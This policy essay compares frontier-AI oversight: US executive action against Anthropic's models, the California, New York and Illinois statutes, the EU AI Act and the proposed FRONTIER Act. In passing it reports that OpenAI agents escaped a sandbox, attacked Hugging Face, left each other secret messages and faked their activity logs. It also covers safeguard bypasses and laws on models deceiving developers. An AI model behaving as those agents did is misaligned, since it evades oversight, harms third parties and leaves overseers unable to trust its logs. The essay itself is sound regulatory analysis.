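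The Center for American Progress, which is much friendlier to regulation, sees nearly the same problem. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But it worries that a president could favour his own party, for example by secretly approving early access for its national committee before an election and denying it to the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it easily could, since Lutnick had the power to change the list of approved organizations whenever he chose.

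Supporters of fast executive action have a good argument against abolishing the power, since a serious bypass could spread online within hours, while a typical federal rule takes more than a year from the first notice. Thezvi thought the evidence against Fable 5 was absurd, but still wrote that the White House "absolutely needs" to be able to demand that a company take such a model offline when it has a good reason. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in a statute. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, also written by a supporter of oversight, objects that officials chose the "least answerable instrument" available.

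Congress's broad delegation explains much of what went wrong. Lutnick could single out one developer without showing that its model was more dangerous than others on sale, and he could leave the restrictions in place indefinitely. Congress had also removed most of the judicial review that might have made him explain his decision. But he could have written a narrower letter under the same statute. Leaving out Mythos 5, for instance, would have let defenders keep working while Anthropic repaired Fable's safeguards.

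In another respect Congress had delegated too little. It had given no official a clear power to pause a dangerous model for everyone, so Lutnick used a law about foreigners and relied on how hard it was to tell them apart from Americans. If Anthropic had checked passports when customers signed up, Americans could have kept using a model that the government considered too dangerous to leave online. A statute allowing a short suspension for all users would give officials more direct power over models, and could be easier to limit.

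The missing explanation was a failure of procedure. Congress could require written reasons within a few days, a second department's agreement and an early expiry date without slowing the first response. A classified annex could hold any details of a bypass that would help attackers. Commerce also had a more public option under its existing rules. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have put models with certain technical features in a temporary category on its control list, so that every developer would know which models were controlled.

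Someone would still have to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. Congress could put criteria like these in a statute and let an agency set the scores that justify a suspension. The agency would need its own experts to check the scale, since it would be used to regulate the companies writing it.

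Anthropic has also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. CAISI could use the help, but it would then depend on a company it is supposed to judge. BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. More enforcement agents could catch more chip smugglers, but they could not have determined whether Amazon's method made Fable 5 dangerous. CAISI could make that kind of determination, but its budget request is less than a tenth the size of BIS's.

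## California, New York, Illinois and the European Union: how other legislatures divided the work

When the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic in June 2026, California already had a statute for frontier models. New York's governor had signed another, Illinois followed in July, and the European Union had regulated such models since August 2025. All four laws require developers to assess the worst risks of their models and report serious incidents. They differ much more in how much officials can change those duties.

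### The four laws side by side

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later. The EU's AI Act also regulates many ordinary uses of AI, but the table covers only the duties it sets for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
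| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 creates a presumption |
| Revenue that triggers the heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | No revenue test |
| Who may change the compute threshold | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Legislature, with yearly advice from a new AI office | Legislature | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
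| Who may write rules | Office of Emergency Services, only to accept equivalent federal reporting rules | The AI office, with broad power | Emergency agency issues reporting procedures and guidance | Commission; outside experts drafted a voluntary code |
| Who receives incident reports, and when | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | The AI office, within 72 hours | Emergency agency and Attorney General, within 72 hours | EU AI Office, "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
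| Who enforces, and the maximum penalty | Attorney General; $1 million per violation | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General; $3 million | Commission; 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Staff and money | Existing state offices; no fee on developers | First full-time hire in September 2026; fees on large developers | Existing emergency agency; fees on large developers | More than 125 staff in the AI Office; EU budget |

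GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, would fall above the European threshold and below the American ones. The California and New York statutes specify that a developer must count the computation it uses to fine-tune a model as well as to train it originally.

The penalties differ more than the thresholds. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in the European Union and $1 million per violation in California. California and New York require every developer above the compute threshold to report incidents, but their main penalty clauses apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A start-up above the compute threshold but below that revenue would have to report incidents but would face no specified fine for failing to do so.

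### California: fixed definitions and a missed incident

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis July 2025* (2025) describes an earlier version of California's SB 53 that let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), leaves the definitions to the legislature. The Department of Technology must recommend changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, considering whether a developer could tell before training begins that the law will apply. Companies can rely on the number in the statute, but the legislature must pass another act to correct it.

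Legislators also amended the bill so that some incidents must be reported only if they cause actual harm, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee's later analysis, *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025).

The narrower duty failed its first big test, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Jonathan Snow, a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

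SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

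KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap partly to the exclusion for tests. Arnold and Llerena (2026) read that exclusion more narrowly in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They argue that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to make the models deceive OpenAI. They thought the hardest condition to prove would be a greater risk of catastrophe.

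Their reading of the exclusion seems better, and later evidence strengthens the case that there was deception. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported in August that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Even so, the state's answer is defensible, because nobody had died and the financial damage was limited. The definition is defective because officials need the facts of an incident to judge whether it shows a greater risk, but they have no right to a report until someone has made that judgment.

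The Office of Emergency Services cannot fix this by regulation, because it can write rules only to recognize federal reporting requirements as a substitute. The Department of Technology's annual review may not help either. The department must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the law schedules no review of the definition of an incident, which is the part that failed. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom said SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is true of the companies it covers.

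Even a valid report may contain little, because California asks only for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena want officials to be able to ask how the agents escaped, how long the company took to notice and whether it had seen earlier warnings. They would give agencies power to investigate and limited power to revise the reporting rules.

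After almost a year, the state has not established how well developers obey the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed the stricter SB 1047, has since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

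A lack of money may be part of the problem. Every three months, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The office handles these submissions through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, alongside other cybersecurity work. SB 53 created no specialist regulator and no fee to pay for one. It includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but the group designing it can start work only if the legislature appropriates money.

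### New York: a regulator with power to add duties

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 took most of their definitions from California. New York made the duties more precise but gave officials more power over them than California did.

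The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office called DIGIT inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. DIGIT can write rules to carry out the act and consider additional reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency. The department has some relevant experience, since it has required financial companies since 2017 to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours.

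DIGIT could probably demand a detailed follow-up after a critical incident, because the statute mentions such information as an example. Its power to require reports about an attack like the one on Hugging Face is less clear. New York copied California's four categories, and a developer could argue that DIGIT may require more details in a report but may not add a fifth category.

State courts enforce their own limits on delegation. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down an agency's indoor smoking rules because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. Legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on the subject, which counted against the agency. The RAISE Act gives DIGIT better guidance than that agency had, but a short amendment covering serious escapes and intrusions would be safer than relying on a broad reading of the rulemaking clause.

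New York's registration scheme gives officials a current list of the companies they oversee, which California lacks. A large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes. DIGIT publishes the list but does not approve the companies' models, so registration is not a license to release them.

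DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category. The Attorney General may also be able to seek the larger penalties for a missing document. DIGIT can impose its own fines after a hearing. *SEC v. Jarkesy* does not affect that power because the Seventh Amendment right to a civil jury does not apply to the states.

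Large developers must also pay the office's costs. The act requires "pro rata shares" but leaves the formula to the department. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies split the cost equally, each would pay $1 million. New York could build a far larger staff without burdening taxpayers or noticeably affecting the companies. However, a regulator funded by only a few companies needs some protection from their complaints about its budget.

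DIGIT's staff is still very small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on September 21, just over three months before the law took effect, that Marc Gilman would become deputy director. Gilman is a former head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened registration on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit and said she was hiring for it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

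New York's office, DIGIT, could also help other states, because it may share incident reports and companies' summaries of internal risks with other government bodies. California's sharing clause covers incident reports and employee reports but does not mention those summaries. The summaries matter because companies often run their most capable models internally before releasing them, as OpenAI was doing in July. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing the material through a platform that financial regulators already have for confidential information.

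None of this has yet been tested by a real incident. DIGIT's first annual report is due in 2028, and until then its staffing and first regulations will be the best evidence of whether New York gains much from its broader delegation.

### Illinois: outside auditors from 2028

Illinois put its law under the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which consults the Attorney General. The state copied the other states' definition of an incident, so its law has the same gap that kept the Hugging Face attack out of California's reporting system. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of each large developer, starting January 1, 2028, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

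An auditor will examine whether the developer substantially followed its own safety framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor's report must also cover internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. It keeps the full version for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years.

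Suppose a developer promises to test how much each model could help someone make biological weapons, and to delay release if the score exceeds 60 percent. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the test and obeyed the limit. But if 60 percent is much too high, the developer could release a dangerous model and still comply with its framework. The state also starts with the redacted report, so its officials may know less about the developer than the auditor does.

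Compulsory audits should still produce better evidence than voluntary ones. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents, OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Illinois requires annual audits and, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, sets rules for access, so developers will have less freedom to choose what outsiders see.

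It is harder to guarantee the quality of the auditors. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois has no system for licensing and overseeing them. A company could choose the least demanding firm that meets the law's qualifications and discloses its conflicts of interest. Legislators revised those qualifications after hearing concerns from Anthropic, the emergency agency and others, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*. The same amendments make large developers pay for running the law. Nobody can judge the audits until the first ones appear in 2028, and Congress may override all three state laws before then.

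### Europe: a threshold the executive can move

The European Union gave its executive, the European Commission, the power to change the threshold. The Commission proposes and enforces EU laws, while the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, pass them. The AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose" models and adds stricter duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU.

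The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in the stricter category. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The developer may then argue that the model does not pose systemic risks despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the category because of its capabilities, number of users or similar factors. DeepSeek's V3 falls below the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it. The American states have no equivalent way to cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

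The Commission may change the threshold through a "delegated act", a binding measure that amends or adds to part of a law. The AI Act allows this when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make the old threshold a poor guide to which models are most advanced. The Commission first consults experts from the national governments. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.

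Parliament can block the change with a majority of all its members, and the Council with a qualified majority of governments. Either can also revoke the Commission's power. The US Congress lost its comparable veto over agencies in *Chadha*, so European legislators can delegate with less fear of losing control. However, a review can delay a change by six months, though Parliament and the Council can shorten the wait by announcing early that they will not object.

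The EU treaties also limit what legislators may delegate. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Commission to amend only "non-essential elements" of a law, and the legislators must define the purpose, content, scope and duration of the power. In the AI Act, they set the duration at five years, renewed automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

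In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as essential. The Council had the power to add details to a border law, and used it to set rules for patrols at sea, including when guards could stop ships, search them and take people to another country. The Court annulled the rules, holding that such choices belonged in legislation because they were political and could seriously affect people's fundamental rights.

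This test is stricter than the American intelligible principle because it reserves some decisions for the legislature, however good its guidance is. A new compute threshold would probably pass, since the legislators had already decided to regulate models with systemic risk and had given technical reasons for changing the threshold. A delegated act that required licenses for all new models would almost certainly fail.

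### The AI Office and its code

The AI Office, which the Commission set up within its own administration in 2024, supervises these models. The Commission says the office has more than 125 staff, including engineers, lawyers and economists. Many of them promote AI research and industry or work on other parts of the Act, so fewer examine frontier models. The office still has a much stronger start than DIGIT, with its single full-time hire.

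The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Legislators left out most of the technical detail and told the AI Office to encourage a code of practice instead. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. They published the code on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the statutory deadline and just over three weeks before the duties began.

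Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. A company that follows the code has an accepted way to show compliance, while one that refuses has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, complaining that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The legislators also allowed the Commission to write binding common rules if the experts did not produce an adequate code in time.

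Under the code, a signatory has two days to make a first report about serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The breach category would fit an attack like the one on Hugging Face better than the American states' definition does, because it doesn't require an injury. It is less clear whether the code covered the unreleased OpenAI model involved, since the Act mainly regulates models that companies offer in Europe.

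For the first year, the Commission's AI Office could advise developers but not fine them. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or through hired experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. California's and New York's statutes don't give officials a comparable right to test a model or the power to take one off the market.

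Four months is too short to judge how well the Commission uses these powers, because a serious evaluation takes time and a developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice. American officials may still benefit from the results. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets European authorities share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable agreements.

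### Technical standards that came too late

The EU had more trouble with AI systems used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, lending and policing. The Act calls these systems "high-risk" and requires good data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. A company choosing software to rank job applicants needs to know what level is appropriate, and legislators expected most of the answer to come from technical standards.

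In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organizations, to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems. A company that followed an approved standard would be legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty. But the organizations missed their April 2025 deadline, and the Commission then missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The first of these duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, even if the standards were unfinished.

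In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted the duties to begin a set time after it confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new law postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. The law took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

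The delay spared companies from having to guess at the standards, but people whose job and loan applications these systems assess lost 16 months of protection. Companies that had prepared on time also gained less from doing so. Under the AI Act, the Commission could instead have written temporary "common specifications" itself. That would have required technical staff and might have produced worse standards, but the basic protections could have started earlier.

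CISA's late cyber reporting rule also delayed a legal duty, but Congress never had to vote on that delay. The EU had set a date in legislation, so its legislators had to vote publicly to move it. They did so in about eight months, faster than many American agencies write a rule.

They also used the Omnibus to ban apps that create fake nude images of people without their consent. That ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, a year before the first postponed duties, because companies can comply with it without a European standard for accuracy.

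## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals: the powers now proposed

By passing the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), Congress could override much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would let the Commerce Department write safety rules for AI developers, license private inspectors and suspend a dangerous model.

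Seven weeks earlier, in June 2026, the two sponsors had published a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its 269 pages also covered subjects such as education and cybersecurity. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the two texts, calls the July bill the "frontier-oversight core" of that draft. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The new text may correct some of the faults in the July version, which the House sent to committee.

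### Duties that grow with the developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning toward it. Any company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the day of release and tell the government about critical safety incidents.

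Further duties depend on how much a developer has earned, and how much it has spent on AI development, over the previous three years. A "large" developer, which has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion, must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer, which has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, must also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge how well it manages catastrophic risk. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, argues that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

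A company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the AI spending test. A laboratory that raised $8 billion from investors, spent it all on one model and sold nothing would need no safety framework and no auditor. If it did not release the model, it would not have to publish a report either, and only incident reporting and the emergency power would apply to it. The revenue test exempts start-ups, but a start-up that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor.

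The sponsors improved on the states' definition of an incident. Theft of a model's weights and "loss of control" both count even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control". After the attack, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

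### What Congress would fix, and what officials would decide

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and receive the reports, while the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to suspend a model.

| Power | What the bill fixes | What officials decide | Money provided | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set minimum requirements for safety frameworks | Nine subjects; a rule within 180 days | How demanding each requirement is | None | Public comment and court review |
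| Define major changes to a model or framework | General definitions; a rule within 180 days | Detailed criteria | None | Public comment and court review |
| License IVOs | Independence from the industry; reports at least every six months; a rule within 180 days | Acceptable methods; who gets or loses a license | None | GAO's annual report on the market |
| Change the thresholds | Starting figures for computation, revenue and spending | Increases only | None | Published review every two years |
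| Receive incident reports | A 72-hour deadline and basic contents | Any extra information required | None | Yearly report to Congress |
| Register large developers | Yearly filing; $10,000 a day for failing to register | The form and the fee | Fees on large developers | Public list of companies |
| Suspend or restrict a model | 45 days at first, then up to 90 days at a time | Whether the risk is imminent and what to restrict | None | Written reasons, a hearing, court review and notice to Congress |

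The 180-day deadlines look unrealistic. All three rules must go through public notice and comment, and the Under Secretary would have less than half the median time the Cato Institute found between a first notice and a final rule. The Secretary would also have to find and appoint the Under Secretary during those 180 days.

A late rule on safety frameworks would do limited damage because the bill itself lists what a framework must cover, including protection of model weights and the company's reasons for releasing a model. The duty to publish a framework also starts a year after enactment, whether or not the rule is ready. Congress didn't include a start date that applied without a rule in its 2022 law on cyber incidents.

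The sponsors repeated that mistake with IVOs. Very large developers would have to hire one within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that can take on a client, but the bill sets no deadline for that first license. An administration that disliked the scheme could stop it by licensing nobody, much as the EPA avoided regulating toxic pollutants by not listing them. Congress could prevent this by setting a date after which any assessor that meets the bill's independence test may do the work provisionally.

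### Auditors and inspectors

An annual auditor, like those Illinois will require from 2028, checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, whereas an IVO could object that the framework itself is too lenient.

The IVO would also have better access than outside investigators usually get. A developer must give it access to unredacted records, systems and staff, including those involved in internal use of unreleased models. The IVO sends each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot soften the findings first. The company then has 14 days to describe how it will address the findings, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether that response is enough.

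But the bill does not clearly require the company to follow the IVO's recommendations. It sets fines for denying access, missing a report or misrepresenting the facts. One clause tells the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might cover developers. Because the clause appears in a list of rules for IVOs, a developer could argue that it concerns only an IVO's own failings. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide that question without deferring to the agency's interpretation. Until they did, a company that rejected its IVO's advice would face bad publicity and perhaps an emergency order, but no certain penalty.

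Drafting errors make the penalties even less certain. The list of offences includes breaking subsection (k), which only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, but omits breaches of the duties to keep records and to show officials unredacted material. The sponsors probably meant to include at least one of these. The text on annual audits is also inconsistent, since one clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted report while another requires the company to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. The bill also repeatedly cites its numbered definitions by letter, but this is harmless because the letters match the numbers, with (l) standing for paragraph 12.

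### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary may raise the compute threshold by regulation but may not lower it. This reassures small companies that officials won't gradually extend the law to them, but it also prevents officials from covering smaller models if better algorithms make them dangerous.

Suppose a company trains a model in 2027 with 4 × 10^26 operations, and tests show that it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same abilities to a third each year. That rate is an assumption, but the result does not depend much on the exact figure:

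> 2027: 4 × 10^26 operations
>
> 2028: 4 × 10^26 ÷ 3 = about 1.3 × 10^26
>
> 2029: 4 × 10^26 ÷ 9 = about 4.4 × 10^25

By 2029 another company could build an equally dangerous model with less than half the threshold amount. The company would not have to report incidents involving that model to the government, and the Secretary could not suspend it, because the emergency power covers only frontier models. If algorithms improved more slowly, this would happen a year or two later.

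The instructions to the Under Secretary make the problem worse. The Under Secretary must set thresholds that cover models presenting catastrophic risk, and must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. After the first two-year review, the Under Secretary might have to publish a finding that the threshold missed dangerous models, yet be unable to change it.

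State legislatures could not fill the gap, because the bill stops them from imposing new duties about catastrophic risks on the developer of any AI model, however little computation it took to train. The preemption clause therefore covers many more developers than the federal duties do.

Congress could let officials lower the threshold after public comment and at least 180 days' notice, the same safeguards the bill sets for raising it. It could also let the government designate a smaller model based on what it can do, as the European Union does. Either change would give companies less certainty, but a low training cost is a weak reason to exempt the developer of a model that can help make pathogens.

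### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

An IVO must decide whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits a year, and the only disaster to consider would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is one in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes easily. If the chance is one in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. The break-even chance is one in 50. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance, so two careful assessors could reach opposite answers about the same model.

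The test is also lenient because it compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, rather than comparing the cost of each additional safeguard with the losses it would prevent. A model with $20 billion in benefits and $5 billion in expected losses would pass, even if a $100 million safeguard could cut those losses to $1 billion. The more useful a model is, the more risk the test allows. The Under Secretary could perhaps correct this in the rules for assessments by requiring IVOs to consider each reasonable safeguard separately.

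Congress would delegate a political choice here as well as a technical one. Someone has to decide how many expected deaths a faster cure can justify, and whether benefits to a company's customers can offset risks to everyone else. Senator Schmitt's complaint that legislators avoid accountability by passing vague statutes applies well to this definition. Applicants for a license would propose their own methods, the Under Secretary would approve them, and each developer would choose which licensed IVO to hire.

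A developer would prefer a lenient IVO. To discourage leniency, the bill requires IVOs to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. It also requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if models it approved turn out to have unacceptable risks, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. But nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This limit should help IVOs get started, since few insurers would cover them against a trillion-dollar claim, but it leaves the Under Secretary almost alone in disciplining careless ones.

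### An Under Secretary without an office

The July bill creates the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions. It has no section setting up an office, authorizes no money and gives no special power to hire experts. Its fees can pay only for registering companies, and it does not mention CAISI. The June draft, by contrast, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal 2027 through 2029, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows. It would also have given CAISI a basis in law, with a director chosen by the Secretary, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains.

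At $250,000 per specialist, $100 million would pay for 400 people. The $100 million would only have been an authorization, and Congress might have appropriated much less. Still, a named sum gives appropriators a starting point and shows that the sponsors expected the work to cost money.

The Under Secretary's work would be demanding more for its difficulty than its volume. If ten companies counted as large and six of those as very large, the Under Secretary would receive about 40 summaries of internal risk, ten audits and at least 12 IVO assessments a year. A few dozen clerks could file these documents, but reviewers would need much rarer skills to notice that an IVO used a weak test or that a summary omits the most worrying experiment.

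The department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation, but the Secretary alone would choose this one. Skipping confirmation would fill the post sooner but deny senators a chance to question the person who sets the rules for the whole industry. The Secretary could also replace an Under Secretary who reached inconvenient conclusions.

Neither official would have a general right to test a model. IVOs and auditors could examine a developer's systems, and the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment from an IVO, but government scientists would need the company's permission to run their own tests. If the first IVO received its license two years after enactment, the Secretary would have an emergency power for those two years with no licensed inspector to advise on its use. Congress could fix this by moving the June draft's section on CAISI into the bill and adding a right to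 test models.

### Suspending a model

The bill's emergency power is a response to the kind of order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June. The Secretary of Commerce could stop or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could apply to all users, so the Secretary would no longer need a rule about foreigners to shut a model down for everyone. An order could also cover only part of a model's use, such as access without a particular safeguard.

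The Secretary may begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The longest version of the process would go like this:

- **Day 0:** The provisional order takes effect when the company receives it. It must give preliminary reasons and state what would end it.
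- **Day 3:** Congress must have a copy.
- **Day 10:** The company's time to ask for a hearing runs out.
- **Day 40:** The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided, if the company asked on the tenth day.
- **Day 45:** The provisional order ends unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one, supported by written findings.
- **Day 135:** A final order issued on the 45th day ends unless the Secretary makes new findings and renews it for up to 90 more days.

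At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the company the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. The Secretary would also have to cancel an order once the company meets the stated conditions, and answer any request to cancel within 14 days. Anthropic had none of these rights. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could carry up to ten years in prison.

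These protections have a large gap at the start. Apart from certain constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order unless a final order followed. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A Secretary could use the new power just as briefly, cancel the order before the 45th day and never have to defend the evidence to a judge. The Secretary would have to publish the reasons for cancelling it, with redactions, but would not have to publish a provisional order that simply expired. Congress could close the gap by letting a judge hear the company within, say, ten days while the order stayed in force.

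The standard for suspending a model is loose. The bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. A risk can be present for years without being about to cause harm, so read literally, the bill would let the Secretary suspend almost any model with a serious hazard. A developer would argue that "imminent" must also mean that harm is near, and the section's title and short deadlines support that view. Congress should specify how soon harm must be likely to occur for a risk to count as imminent.

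Anthropic's main defence in June, that other models could produce the same results as Fable 5, might also be weaker under the bill. The bill excludes risks from publicly accessible information, but only if people can get it from a source "other than a foundation model", so an answer from a rival's chatbot would not count. Anthropic could still point out that the definition separately covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". The rule against counting other models is sensible, since without it each company could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to another company's, but the two phrases need to agree.

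Before making findings for a final order, the Secretary must apply any relevant assessment methods that the Secretary has published. If the Secretary has published none, the Secretary can make those findings without a technical assessment. This creates an incentive not to publish methods, the kind of secrecy that outsiders objected to in the White House's testing framework. A deadline for publishing methods would remove that incentive.

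### Closing the other routes

The sponsors want this process to be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to the new section, and a developer could sue to stop an official who used another process. If the clause had been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce Secretary Lutnick's export letter was invalid.

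It might not have won. Whether the clause applies depends on the government's reason for acting, and Lutnick cited the danger that Russian or Chinese military intelligence might use the models. An official could describe a restriction as foreign policy or ordinary national security and avoid the words "catastrophic risk". A court would have to decide, from records that officials wrote with the clause in mind, whether catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

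Officials could also still pressure companies informally under the bill. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June in response to a government request. The bill makes an improper restriction "unenforceable", which does little to help a company that has agreed to one. Congress could require officials to report such requests to the same committees that would receive emergency orders.

### How the courts' tests apply

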